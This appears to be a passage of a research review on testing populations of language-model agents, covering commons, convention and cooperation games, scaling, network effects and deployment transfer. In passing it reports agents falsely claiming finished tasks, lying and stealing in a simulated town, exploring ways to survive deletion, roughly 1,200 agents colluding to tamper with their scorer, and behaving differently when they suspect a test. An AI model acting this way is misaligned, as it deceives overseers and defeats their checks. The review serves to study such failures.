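A tester's instructions can lead agents to the behaviour that the tester then reports. In one AI Village game, the rules said that some agents would be secret saboteurs who had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. A DeepSeek agent mistook another agent's badly indented code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted the innocent agent out. Because the agents had been warned about saboteurs, the game doesn't show how suspicious they normally are. The tester should run several versions of the prompt, including one with no hint of the failure.

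It isn't always obvious which words in a prompt matter. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a price cut more tempting. The average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

Choosing the outcome measure after the runs can also lead to false alarms. Sandbox logs are so detailed that something in them will nearly always look strange. If a tester checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A tester can still find a new measure in the logs, as long as they then check it on fresh runs.

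Dramatic runs attract more attention than their frequency justifies. An event that happens in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, and it may well be the one everyone quotes. The 2.4 million requests come from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't say how typical it was. A good report includes the number of runs, the full range of outcomes, and the method used to choose examples.

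Automatic graders can share the agents' blind spots, especially if they run on the same model. In some of Lee's all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at a price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. A grader that read only their explanations might well accept them, but calculating the profits would reveal the shortfall. The agents studied by Shapira and colleagues sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Graders should therefore check the state of the environment wherever possible. For judgments that need a language model, the tester can use graders from several developers, mix transcripts with known failures among the real ones, and count how many of those failures each grader catches.

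## What language-model populations do with commons, conventions and cooperation

A sandbox result is easier to judge when the tester can calculate the best outcome the group could reach. Economists have designed many games with this property, and researchers now have language-model agents play them. In a commons game, agents share a resource that they can use up. In a convention game, they need to make matching choices, though no choice is better in itself. In a cooperation game, each agent can give up something to produce a benefit that goes mostly to the others.

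### A lake that five agents can empty

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a commons game that several later studies extend. Five agents run on the same model and share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit:

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

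If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A full lake can recover from a total catch of 50 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 over a 12-month run. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

Many models of the time did that. Agents running on Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B or Claude 3 Haiku emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues also ran two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river, for a total of 15 runs per model. The resource lasted all 12 months in eight runs with GPT-4o, seven with Claude 3 Opus, six with GPT-4 Turbo, three with Qwen 110B and one with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with the other eight models in the main comparison.

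The successes were fragile. When a selfish agent joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Without the monthly discussions, the more successful models overused the resource by 22%.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues credit universalisation, the habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting. But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable amount, which many models couldn't work out. A third condition that stated the amount without mentioning everyone else would show how much of the benefit came from universalisation.

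### The commons with newer models

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) kept the lake whose fish stock doubles but required each agent to eat 7 units of fish per round. An agent that runs out of both fish and savings leaves for good. Eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five runs each. With a lake capacity of 100, the lake and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and no agent starved in 52.5% of runs. The 72.5% survival rate is far better than most models managed in 2024, but agents that starve also stop fishing, which makes the lake easier to preserve.

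In another condition, the agents could write laws as short Python programs, test them and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%. The increase is only suggestive, because the p-value of 0.035 becomes 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons.

Laws hardly helped when the lake's capacity shrank to 56, which let it yield 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Starvation occurred in all 40 runs without laws and in 39 of 40 with them. The agents often proposed to expel a member, but laws whose preview named the member to be expelled passed only 1.6% of the time. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised the number of successful runs from one to 11, and in ten of those all five agents stayed. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes, but all of them involved removing members. Both results score the same on Rehm's measure, which counts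 starvation but not expulsion, so a tester who regards expulsion as a harm needs a second measure.

The payoffs can matter as much as the model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a $120 pool that, like the fish in GovSim, doubles each round up to a limit. When the agents were equals, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run. Those five included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so the high survival rate isn't a sign of recent progress. The game also gives agents much less reason to overuse the pool than GovSim does. Taking $3 earns an agent one point, but each agent also earns a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool, so the net gain from taking $3 is only a quarter of a point. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing that month.

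Borah then made one agent a "king", who moved last and could take everything that remained. Survival fell to zero with four of the six models. GPT-5 went from surviving all five runs to none, while the older GPT-4o still survived all five. A tester could have found much of this with one agent and a written description of the pool. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the king took 96% of what was left and the pool collapsed at once.

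### Settling on a convention

The drivers in the first section failed because they had learned different conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies how a convention forms. It uses the naming game, in which paired agents each pick a name from a list and score points if the names match. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on one name.

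Some names won more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference among them. A calculation shows how such a collective bias can arise. Suppose agents start by choosing A or B with equal probability, so half the pairs match and half don't. Agents that matched repeat their choice. After a mismatch, agents that said B switch 60% of the time, but agents that said A switch only 40% of the time. In the next round, A is chosen by 60% of the agents from mismatched pairs and half of those from matched pairs, or 55% overall, and its lead then grows.

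Asking a single agent for its first choice would not reveal this bias, but showing it an invented mismatch would.

Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn the existing convention, but the size needed depended on the model and the convention, so there is no general safe percentage. A tester has to start from each convention the population might settle on and add committed agents a few at a time until the convention changes.

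Agents sometimes need a convention for making different choices. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating. A single agent would need eight steps, but if both agents reached for the same ball, neither got it. With randomness turned off, the pair never finished, even when one agent was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both picked the same ball, noticed the collision, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. This is a clear example of a failure that appears only in interaction, since the same agent succeeds by itself.

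Randomness helps only partly. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities over eight balls, they have at most a 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, chance of picking different balls. They reach that maximum by choosing uniformly, but then they have only a 12.5% chance of agreeing when a task requires both to pick the same ball.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues instead instructed each agent to work out from the scene whether the targets should be shared or divided, and to use its label to find its own part. This method succeeded in 99.6% of episodes across their benchmark, compared with 71.1% when each agent tried to predict the other. In GovSim, the method raised the total gain from 207 to 400. The result shows that the failure can be repaired, but the instructions supply much of the missing convention, so agents without them may still fail.

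### When users copy the most successful assistant

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game to study cooperation. One agent decides how much to give another, which receives twice that amount. The recipient doesn't repay the donor, but future donors can take its past behaviour into account. The most successful agents survive into the next generation, and new agents learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

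Reputation is harder to rely on in a large, anonymous group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models and tell it to pursue either the collective good or its own interest. The model writes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program. The programs play 20-round games in which each receives only the number of players who cooperated in the previous round.

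There were three games:

- Public goods: each player keeps one point or contributes it, and the contributions double and are split equally among everyone.
- Collective risk: everyone receives two points if at least half the group gives up one point each.
- Commons: each player harvests a shared resource either with restraint or twice as fast.

After several games, each user compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The probability of copying is 50% if the payoffs are equal and rises with the other user's lead. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and a lead of 0.1 raises the probability only to 52.5%. Users occasionally switch model or instruction at random. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations. In the results below, welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

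| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selection led to mostly selfish users and poor outcomes in all three games when groups had 64 members. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the commons game, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a selfish instruction had the largest share, 38%.

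Group size matters partly because of the payoffs. A player that contributes a point to the public good gets back half a point in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Chance also helps cooperation survive in small groups. If half of all users choose "collective", one in 16 random groups of four contains only those users, and these groups do well enough for others to copy them. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion.

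A test with a small group can therefore miss failures that appear in larger groups. Collective strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in a commons with four players but reached only half the possible welfare with 64, even though no players were selfish.

The simulation assumes that users care only about payoffs and can switch easily. Price, habit and trust also influence real users, so the percentages are not forecasts of market share. The final shares also depend on how strongly users respond to payoff differences, but larger groups remained riskier at the other response strengths Willis and colleagues tried.

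### How a model can spread and leave everyone worse off

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured how live models behave when they play a game together. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, which leaves each with 20.

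Players in the same group share a pool and face the same risk of loss. Unless that loss is certain, a player that contributes less than the others therefore has a higher expected payoff than they do, even if its low contribution makes the group fail.

Suppose everyone uses Claude Haiku 4.5 and one user switches to GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude is the resident model and Luna is the entrant. The table shows expected payoffs per player at p = 0.5. The last column is calculated from the others.

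| Luna players | Claude players | Luna's payoff | Claude's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.40 | 17.38 | 18.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 20.60 | 17.33 | 18.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 17.33 | 13.97 | 15.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 16.90 | 14.05 | 15.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 16.14 | 14.90 | 15.93 |
| 6 | 0 | 17.52 | – | 17.52 |

The first user to switch from Claude to Luna earns 21.40, up from the 18.75 each user earned when everyone used Claude. Those still using Claude now earn 17.38. Luna earns more than Claude in every mixed group, so the remaining users have a reason to switch too. Once everyone has switched, each user earns 17.52, less than the original 18.75.

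When six Claude agents played together at this risk level, they always reached the target and contributed about 21.25 units each. The extra 1.25 is a safety margin for when a partner contributes too little. Luna agents benefit from the margin but don't supply it. Averaged over three risk levels, groups with one Luna player reached the target 97% of the time, and groups with five reached it 53% of the time.

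Whether one entrant's model spreads to every user depends partly on luck. Its fixation probability is the chance that it eventually takes over the whole population instead of dying out. If the two models always earned the same, this probability would be 1/N in a population of N users, because each user's current choice would be equally likely to be the one that spreads to everyone. With six users, that is about 17%.

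For a population of six, write d₁ for the entrant's lead over the resident when one user has it, d₂ for its lead when two do, and so on. In the copying rule that Huynh and colleagues used, a user copies another with a probability that depends on the difference in payoff, and the fixation probability is:

ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₁−d₂) + … + e^(−d₁−d₂−d₃−d₄−d₅))

Luna's leads in the table are 4.02, 3.27, 3.36, 2.85 and 1.24. The first exponential is about 0.018 and the others add less than 0.001, so ρ is about 0.98. In a population of 30 users who meet in random groups of six, ρ is 0.94.

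These payoffs are averages over ten games for each mixed group and 20 for each uniform group, and Huynh and colleagues give no margins of error for the comparison. Luna's lead in mixed groups fits the rule about lower contributors. The final loss is less certain because Luna groups reached the target in 15 of 20 games at p = 0.5, and 20 games can't rule out a true success rate of about 87.5%, which would have given them the same payoff as Claude groups. At p = 0.9, however, the pattern is the same and the loss is larger, from 18.85 to 16.41.

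### The winner depends on the population

Luna's takeover may not last, because other models can enter later. Huynh and colleagues calculated how often a population would consist entirely of each of their five models if new entrants were rare. With six users and p = 0.5, the population is all Qwen3-235B 66% of the time, although groups made up only of Qwen agents never reached the target at that risk. With 30 users, it is all Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly all the time, and groups of that model always reach the target.

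If one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents, it earns 14.40, less than the 20 that Gemini agents earn among themselves. But its low contribution reduces its five partners' payoffs to 13.96. If these six users are the whole population, Qwen looks like the better model, and its chance of taking over the population (its fixation probability) is 48%. In a population of 30, most Gemini users are in other groups and still earn about 20, so nearly everyone who compares payoffs has a reason to keep Gemini, and Qwen's fixation probability is less than one in a trillion.

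This is consistent with the finding by Willis and colleagues that larger groups do worse. They increased the number of agents that play together, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and increased the number of users who compare results. A tester needs to match both numbers to the planned deployment.

The outcome also depends on which models are available. Without Gemini, Luna wins in the larger population at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. At p = 0.1, Qwen wins in populations of both sizes. Predicting which assistant users will adopt therefore requires knowing what else they can choose and how much is at stake.

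### What has changed since 2024

One uncooperative agent can still make a group fail. The selfish newcomer did so in GovSim. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it.

Small changes in wording still have large effects. With neutral wording and no risk of loss, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 18 units, for no possible benefit. When Huynh and colleagues added an opening statement that only the model's own final payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. In Rehm's experiments, a single sentence raised the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

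The link between capability and cooperation has weakened. In 2024, only the largest models ever preserved GovSim's resource. In 2026, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the target in nearly every game with copies of itself, while GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o as king. The typical failure has also changed. The weaker 2024 models took everything at once, whereas four of the five models tested by Huynh and colleagues contributed about as much at zero risk as at other risk levels. Such an agent looks cooperative in a test that keeps the risk constant.

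Old rankings of developers don't reliably predict new results either. Claude agents did best in the donor game, but Willis and colleagues found that the most popular model varied with the game and the group size. The games differ, so the second finding doesn't strictly reverse the first.

### What a test of one agent would have predicted

Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 written problems that asked for a sustainable catch without group interaction. The models' scores accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups' resources lasted. That figure partly reflects a gap between a few good models and the rest, because many of the models scored near the bottom on survival. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time on these solo problems. Discussion improved their behaviour, and a solo test would have made the groups look worse than they were.

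Rehm showed that votes by separate agents can explain a group's failure. He presented a law that expels a member to one agent at a time. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. He kept everything else the same. A tester can find this effect without a live group, but must think to vary the preview.

Qwen also harmed other groups in a predictable way. Huynh and colleagues had it play with five scripted partners that always contributed 2 units. In 47 of 50 games, Qwen contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short. Someone reading a single transcript would probably have noticed this pattern.

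Asking a model what the best choice is tells us much less than watching what it does. When Huynh and colleagues asked whether contributing or keeping everything had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did.

Someone who tested Claude and Luna by running each model only with copies of itself would predict the wrong winner, because the reason users would switch to Luna appears only in mixed groups.

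Mixed groups can also fail more often than groups made up of either model alone. Over three risk levels, Claude groups always reached the target and Luna groups did so 78% of the time, but groups with one Claude and five Luna agents did so only 53% of the time. A likely reason is that Luna tends to contribute nothing in the last round when equal shares from the other players would be enough. For example, if Claude's extra contribution has brought the pool to 110 before the last round, the group needs 10 more units. Five players can supply them by contributing 2 each, so any one player can safely contribute nothing. If two Luna agents both do this, the group misses the target. Tests with scripted partners can't reveal this failure, because the partners keep contributing whatever Luna does.

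## Whether a sandbox result holds in deployment

Claude and Luna agents often missed their shared target in groups of six that played for ten rounds. A company that plans to run hundreds of agents on those two models for a year needs to know whether this result applies to its own system. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a test result holds in the setting of interest.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. One genuine case is enough to show that agents can do something. To claim that agents do it in 5% of groups, the sandbox must resemble the deployment in everything that affects the rate. The claim that agents don't do it is the hardest to extend to deployment, because any difference between the two settings might cause the behavior.

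### Groups larger than the test

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how a group's size changes what it agrees on. Their agents played the naming game with a choice of two words and a memory of five rounds. The researchers tested 11 word pairs and four models, and every agent in a group ran on the same model.

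In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. The effect also depended on group size. A single Llama 3.1 70B agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of at least six. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another, so no single test size is large enough for every combination.

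Large groups are more predictable because chance averages out. In a small group, a few early matches can carry everyone to either word.

The same averaging can keep a large group trapped. In the earlier example of a metastable state, with conformity β = 2 and bias h = 0.2, about 94% of agents support B although they lean towards A. For a group of 50 to escape, about 11 more agents must happen to choose A at around the same time, against the pull of the majority. A group of 1,000 needs about 220. Each of these choices is unlikely and their probabilities multiply, so in simple population models the average wait T grows roughly exponentially with the number of agents N:

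T ≈ c·e^(N·Δ)

Here c sets the time scale and Δ measures how firmly the state holds, per agent. For the example, the response curve gives a Δ of about 0.04. Even with half that, 0.02, the exponential factor is 2.7 for 50 agents and about 5 × 10⁸ for 1,000. If a group of 50 recovers in an hour on average, a group of 1,000 would need about 20,000 years. A tester who watched the small group recover every time would conclude that the problem corrects itself. (The formula assumes that every agent sees the whole group. If agents see only a few neighbours, a small cluster may switch first and spread, which can shorten the wait a great deal.)

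The tester can estimate Δ without running 1,000 agents by measuring the average recovery time at several smaller group sizes and plotting its logarithm against N. The slope is Δ. For example, if groups of 50 take 10 rounds to recover and groups of 100 take 27, Δ is about 0.02.

Flint and colleagues studied large groups in another way. With two words and five remembered rounds, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then had simulated agents choose words using those probabilities. The simulated groups behaved much like groups of live models. This shortcut works only when memory and choices are this limited. To avoid triggering the model's safety training, the prompt asked it to forecast what "Player 1" would choose, and this forecast might differ from what the model would choose if it were the player.

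### Who can reach whom

In most sandboxes, any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same tables to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent meets only its neighbours. In the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, about half the agents had four or five connections and a few hubs had up to 100.

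The researchers let each population settle on a word, then added committed agents that always used the other one. When the committed agents occupied the hubs, they typically needed to make up only 3% of the population to overturn the convention, compared with 16% in random positions and 35% in the least connected ones. Testing in a sandbox without hubs can't reveal this weakness.

A sandbox that lets every agent meet every other can misestimate the share of committed agents needed to overturn a population's preferred word, even when those agents are placed at random. With Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share was 29% in a fully connected population but only 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. With Llama, it rose from 24% to 31%. Whether a population agrees at all can also depend on how its agents are connected. Fully connected Llama populations of 1,000 or more never settled on "young"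 or "old", while those with four neighbours per agent always did.

If the deployment is already running, a tester can take the pattern of connections between agents from its message logs. The tester should place faulty agents in the most connected positions first.

### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a group fails with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be near 3%, and a company running 1,000 such groups might see 30 fail. By the same rule, excluding a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

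### Populations that nobody designed

Agents in a deployment often run on different models, follow different owners' instructions and have different histories. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents at a time in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 places and over 120 tools, and agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. Four runs used one model each, and a fifth mixed all four. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke these rules.

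| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reported the company's statement that Claude agents committed intimidation and theft in the mixed world after following the rules in their own world. The paper's figure of 0.04% comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, and one of the two Claude agents committed all three. The largest change was among the Grok agents, which broke far fewer rules in the mixed world.

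Lying also showed the opposite pattern. The researchers confirmed 18 cases of deception in the all-Claude world, mostly by agents who begged for credits while claiming to have none, and 12 in the mixed world, none by a Claude agent. Whether the mixture made Claude agents behave worse therefore depends on which measure is used, and the numbers are small on both.

The number of runs is a bigger problem. Akkil and colleagues ran each world "several times", without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They say the general character of each world stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, and they describe their comparisons as illustrations, not causal claims. That caution is justified. All the agents in the Grok world died within four days, so its 4.6% covers a much shorter period than the mixed world's 0.4%. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates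 of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much wider spread than the difference between Gemini's two averages.

The researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds agents for businesses. Its chief executive used the results to argue for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits. The company may gain if customers conclude that safeguards inside the models aren't enough. This doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the experiment. The published prompts and logs should make that easier.

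The company released a second experiment in September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes 16 days in seven worlds, while Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight simulations. Barkley reports that the researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation, and that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley doesn't give the number of runs per world, so the report shows that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

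A stronger test would rotate the models through the roles, so that Claude is sometimes the engineer and sometimes the mediator, and repeat each mixture of models many times. The tester would then compare whole runs rather than individual agents. An operator who doesn't know which agents its own will meet can test several plausible populations and report both the worst and the average result.

### Months of running

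Even a long sandbox test, such as one lasting 15 days, is short compared with a deployment. If a tester runs 20 groups for 15 days each and sees no failure in those 300 group-days, the failure rate could still be near 1% a day by the rule of three. At that rate, a group has a 14% chance of failing within 15 days and an 84% chance within six months.

This calculation assumes that the daily risk stays constant, which three things can upset:

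- Memory: agents accumulate notes, mistakes and grudges. A tester can start the sandbox with copies of memories from agents that have already worked for months, and compare the results with those of fresh agents.
- Model updates: a developer may replace the model while the agents keep their old notes. The tester can make the same switch halfway through a run.
- Past outputs: agents read documents that other agents wrote, and some of this text may end up in the training data of later models. The tester can give one group's documents to the next for several generations and measure the harm in each.

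People may also change agents over time. In the public online world that Fan and colleagues describe, an agent's profile, its stored account of its own character and aims, changed more over short periods when human users steered the agent more heavily. This is a correlation, but a sandbox without human users leaves out any such influence.

Testing would take less time if early behaviour predicted later behaviour. Akkil and colleagues report that their worlds had clearly diverged within the first week and suggest that early warning is feasible. But they saw this after they knew how the worlds ended, and a real test would require forecasting new runs. In the mixed world, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, so a straight line through the early days would have predicted too many. The researchers suggest that the population may have restrained itself. A simpler possibility is that the offenders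 had gone, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations and only three of the ten agents survived to the end.

### Groups that recognise a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it thinks the setting is a game. Emergence World gives its agents tools for punching one another and burning down buildings, and a model that sets fire to a town hall there may be playing along with what it takes to be fiction.

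Groups are more likely than single agents to recognise a test. If each of 50 agents independently has a 2% chance of noticing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That agent can then tell the others. A developer who has found that a model rarely recognises solo tests therefore can't assume the same for a group.

Some signs suggest that agents act on such beliefs. Barkley reports that when the agents in the second Emergence experiment believed that humans might shut them down, they explored ways to survive deletion. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe*, a second-hand account of the first experiment, mentions a group that apparently began to suspect it was in a simulation, but doesn't say whether the group's behaviour changed. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is better evidence. According to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents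 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program that scored them. They were responding to the test itself, so they might not behave this way in a deployment without a scorer, but many workplaces also score their agents.

Searching the logs for remarks about tests is a sensible start, but agents may suspect a test without writing it down. A controlled comparison is more informative. The tester tells half the groups that the setting is a simulation, tells the other half nothing, and compares the rates of harm. If the rates differ, recognizing a test affects how the agents behave. If they are equal, either recognition doesn't matter or all the groups had already guessed. To find out which, the tester can make the setting more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks and files, and check whether the rate of harm changes.

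### Stand-ins for people

Much of the criticism of language-model simulations concerns their use as substitutes for people. Reviews of the field, including one by Larooij and Törnberg, treat validation as the central problem. Fan and colleagues call it unsolved, citing such reviews.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) shows why a matching total isn't enough. The researchers repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the people. Each player on a network chose every round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors also got nothing. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with the one whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the human players', a version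 of Llama 4.

Like the people, the Llama agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a steady level, but they varied less from one another. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between individuals of 17 percentage points. The agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. They also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved the match in some respects but did not remove this difference. The researchers had chosen the model for its overall level of cooperation, so the match at that level is weak evidence that the agents behave realistically.

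Differences between individuals affect how a population responds to an intervention, even when the overall cooperation rate is the same. For example, everybody in one population might cooperate 37% of the time, while in another 37% always cooperate and the rest never do. If players may drop any neighbour who defects, the second population soon separates into cooperators and outcasts, while players in the first drop nearly everyone.

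The criticism that AI agents don't behave like people has less force when the agents themselves are the subject. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues for studying populations of AI agents as a distinct scientific subject. In a test for failures that appear only when agents interact, the agents are real and only the setting is artificial, so researchers don't have to show that the agents resemble people. If a group of Llama agents cooperates differently from humans, the result is still good evidence about Llama agents.

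A sandbox result can be expected to hold in deployment only if the sandbox contains the whole agent as it will be deployed, not just the same model. If the deployment includes people, such as customers or supervisors, the sandbox also has to simulate them, which again raises the problem of whether simulated people behave like real ones. For example, researchers who test real shopping agents in a market with simulated shoppers still need to validate the shoppers' behavior.

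AI agents can also reach similar overall results for different reasons, as the two pricing models did with high prices. A tester who finds the same average price in a sandbox and a deployment should therefore still compare the individual agents.

### Moltbook as a field check

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network that admits only AI agents. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. Nobody assigned these agents a common task or chose which of them would meet, so Moltbook can show conditions that sandboxes leave out.

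Passaro and colleagues cite studies which found that hundreds of thousands of agents had organised into communities with a highly hierarchical structure. This structure is probably the most useful thing learned from that network so far, because it makes networks with hubs a more realistic test setting than populations where every agent meets every other. Committed agents also had the most influence at hubs.

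Moltbook is much weaker evidence about what agents do of their own accord. Each agent has an owner, who may have told it what to post or posted from its account. If a thousand agents suddenly promote the same idea, they may have influenced one another, their owners may have given similar instructions, or one person may control many of the accounts. Registration counts don't show how many agents are independent or active.

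An investigator can reduce this problem but not remove it. They can analyse only agents whose owners share their instructions and command logs. They can also repeat the analysis without accounts that post at suspiciously similar times or in similar words, and check whether the finding still holds. They can then test the suspected cause in a sandbox by giving agents the posts they would have seen but no instructions from an owner. If the same idea still spreads, the agents didn't need their owners' instructions to spread it.

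A sandbox result is better supported when testers use it to correctly predict what happens in deployment than when they find a resemblance afterwards. They write down what the deployment should show, such as the share of agents that will adopt a convention by a certain date, before looking at the data.

### A checklist for transfer claims

A poor answer to one of these questions doesn't always invalidate a claim, but it usually limits the claim to the conditions tested.

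1. Is the claim that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it doesn't happen?
2. Did the tester try at least three group sizes, and does the outcome change steadily enough to extend to the deployed size?
3. Do the connections between agents match the deployment, including any hubs?
4. How many independent runs were there, and what failure rate do they leave open for the planned number of groups and months?
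5. Do the models, instructions and owners vary as they will in deployment, and did the models take turns in each role?
6. Did some runs begin with old memories, and will the tester repeat the test after each model update?
7. Did the rate of harm change when the tester told agents that the setting was a simulation, or made it more realistic?
8. Which parts of the setting stand in for people, and has anyone compared them with real individuals as well as with averages?
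9. Has a forecast from the sandbox come true in a live system?
10. Who paid for the test, and would a particular answer help them sell something?

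## Swapping one model for another in a live deployment

The most direct way to check a sandbox forecast is to swap the model in the live system. The users are real people, who adapt, complain or leave. The counterparties are whatever agents other companies have deployed, including kinds that no sandbox designer thought of, and both sides have real money or work at stake. If testers choose at random which agents get the new model, they can also rule out explanations that are hard to exclude in any study of Moltbook, such as owners happening to give their agents similar instructions.

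Companies test many changes on live users, usually through A/B tests. When agents interact, an ordinary A/B test can favour the model that makes everyone worse off.

### Why an ordinary A/B test can pick the worse model

In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random part of its users or agents, leaves the rest on the old version and compares the two averages. Statisticians call the result the difference in means. But the company will eventually put everyone on one version, so it needs to know the global effect:

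global effect = (average outcome if all agents use the new model) − (average outcome if all agents use the old model)

An invented example shows how much the two numbers can differ. A hundred agents send jobs to a shared queue. The queue can complete 100 jobs a minute, minus 0.05 jobs for each request it receives that minute, because handling requests uses capacity. Old agents send one request a minute, while new agents send ten because they retry quickly. The queue divides completed jobs among the agents in proportion to the requests each one sent.

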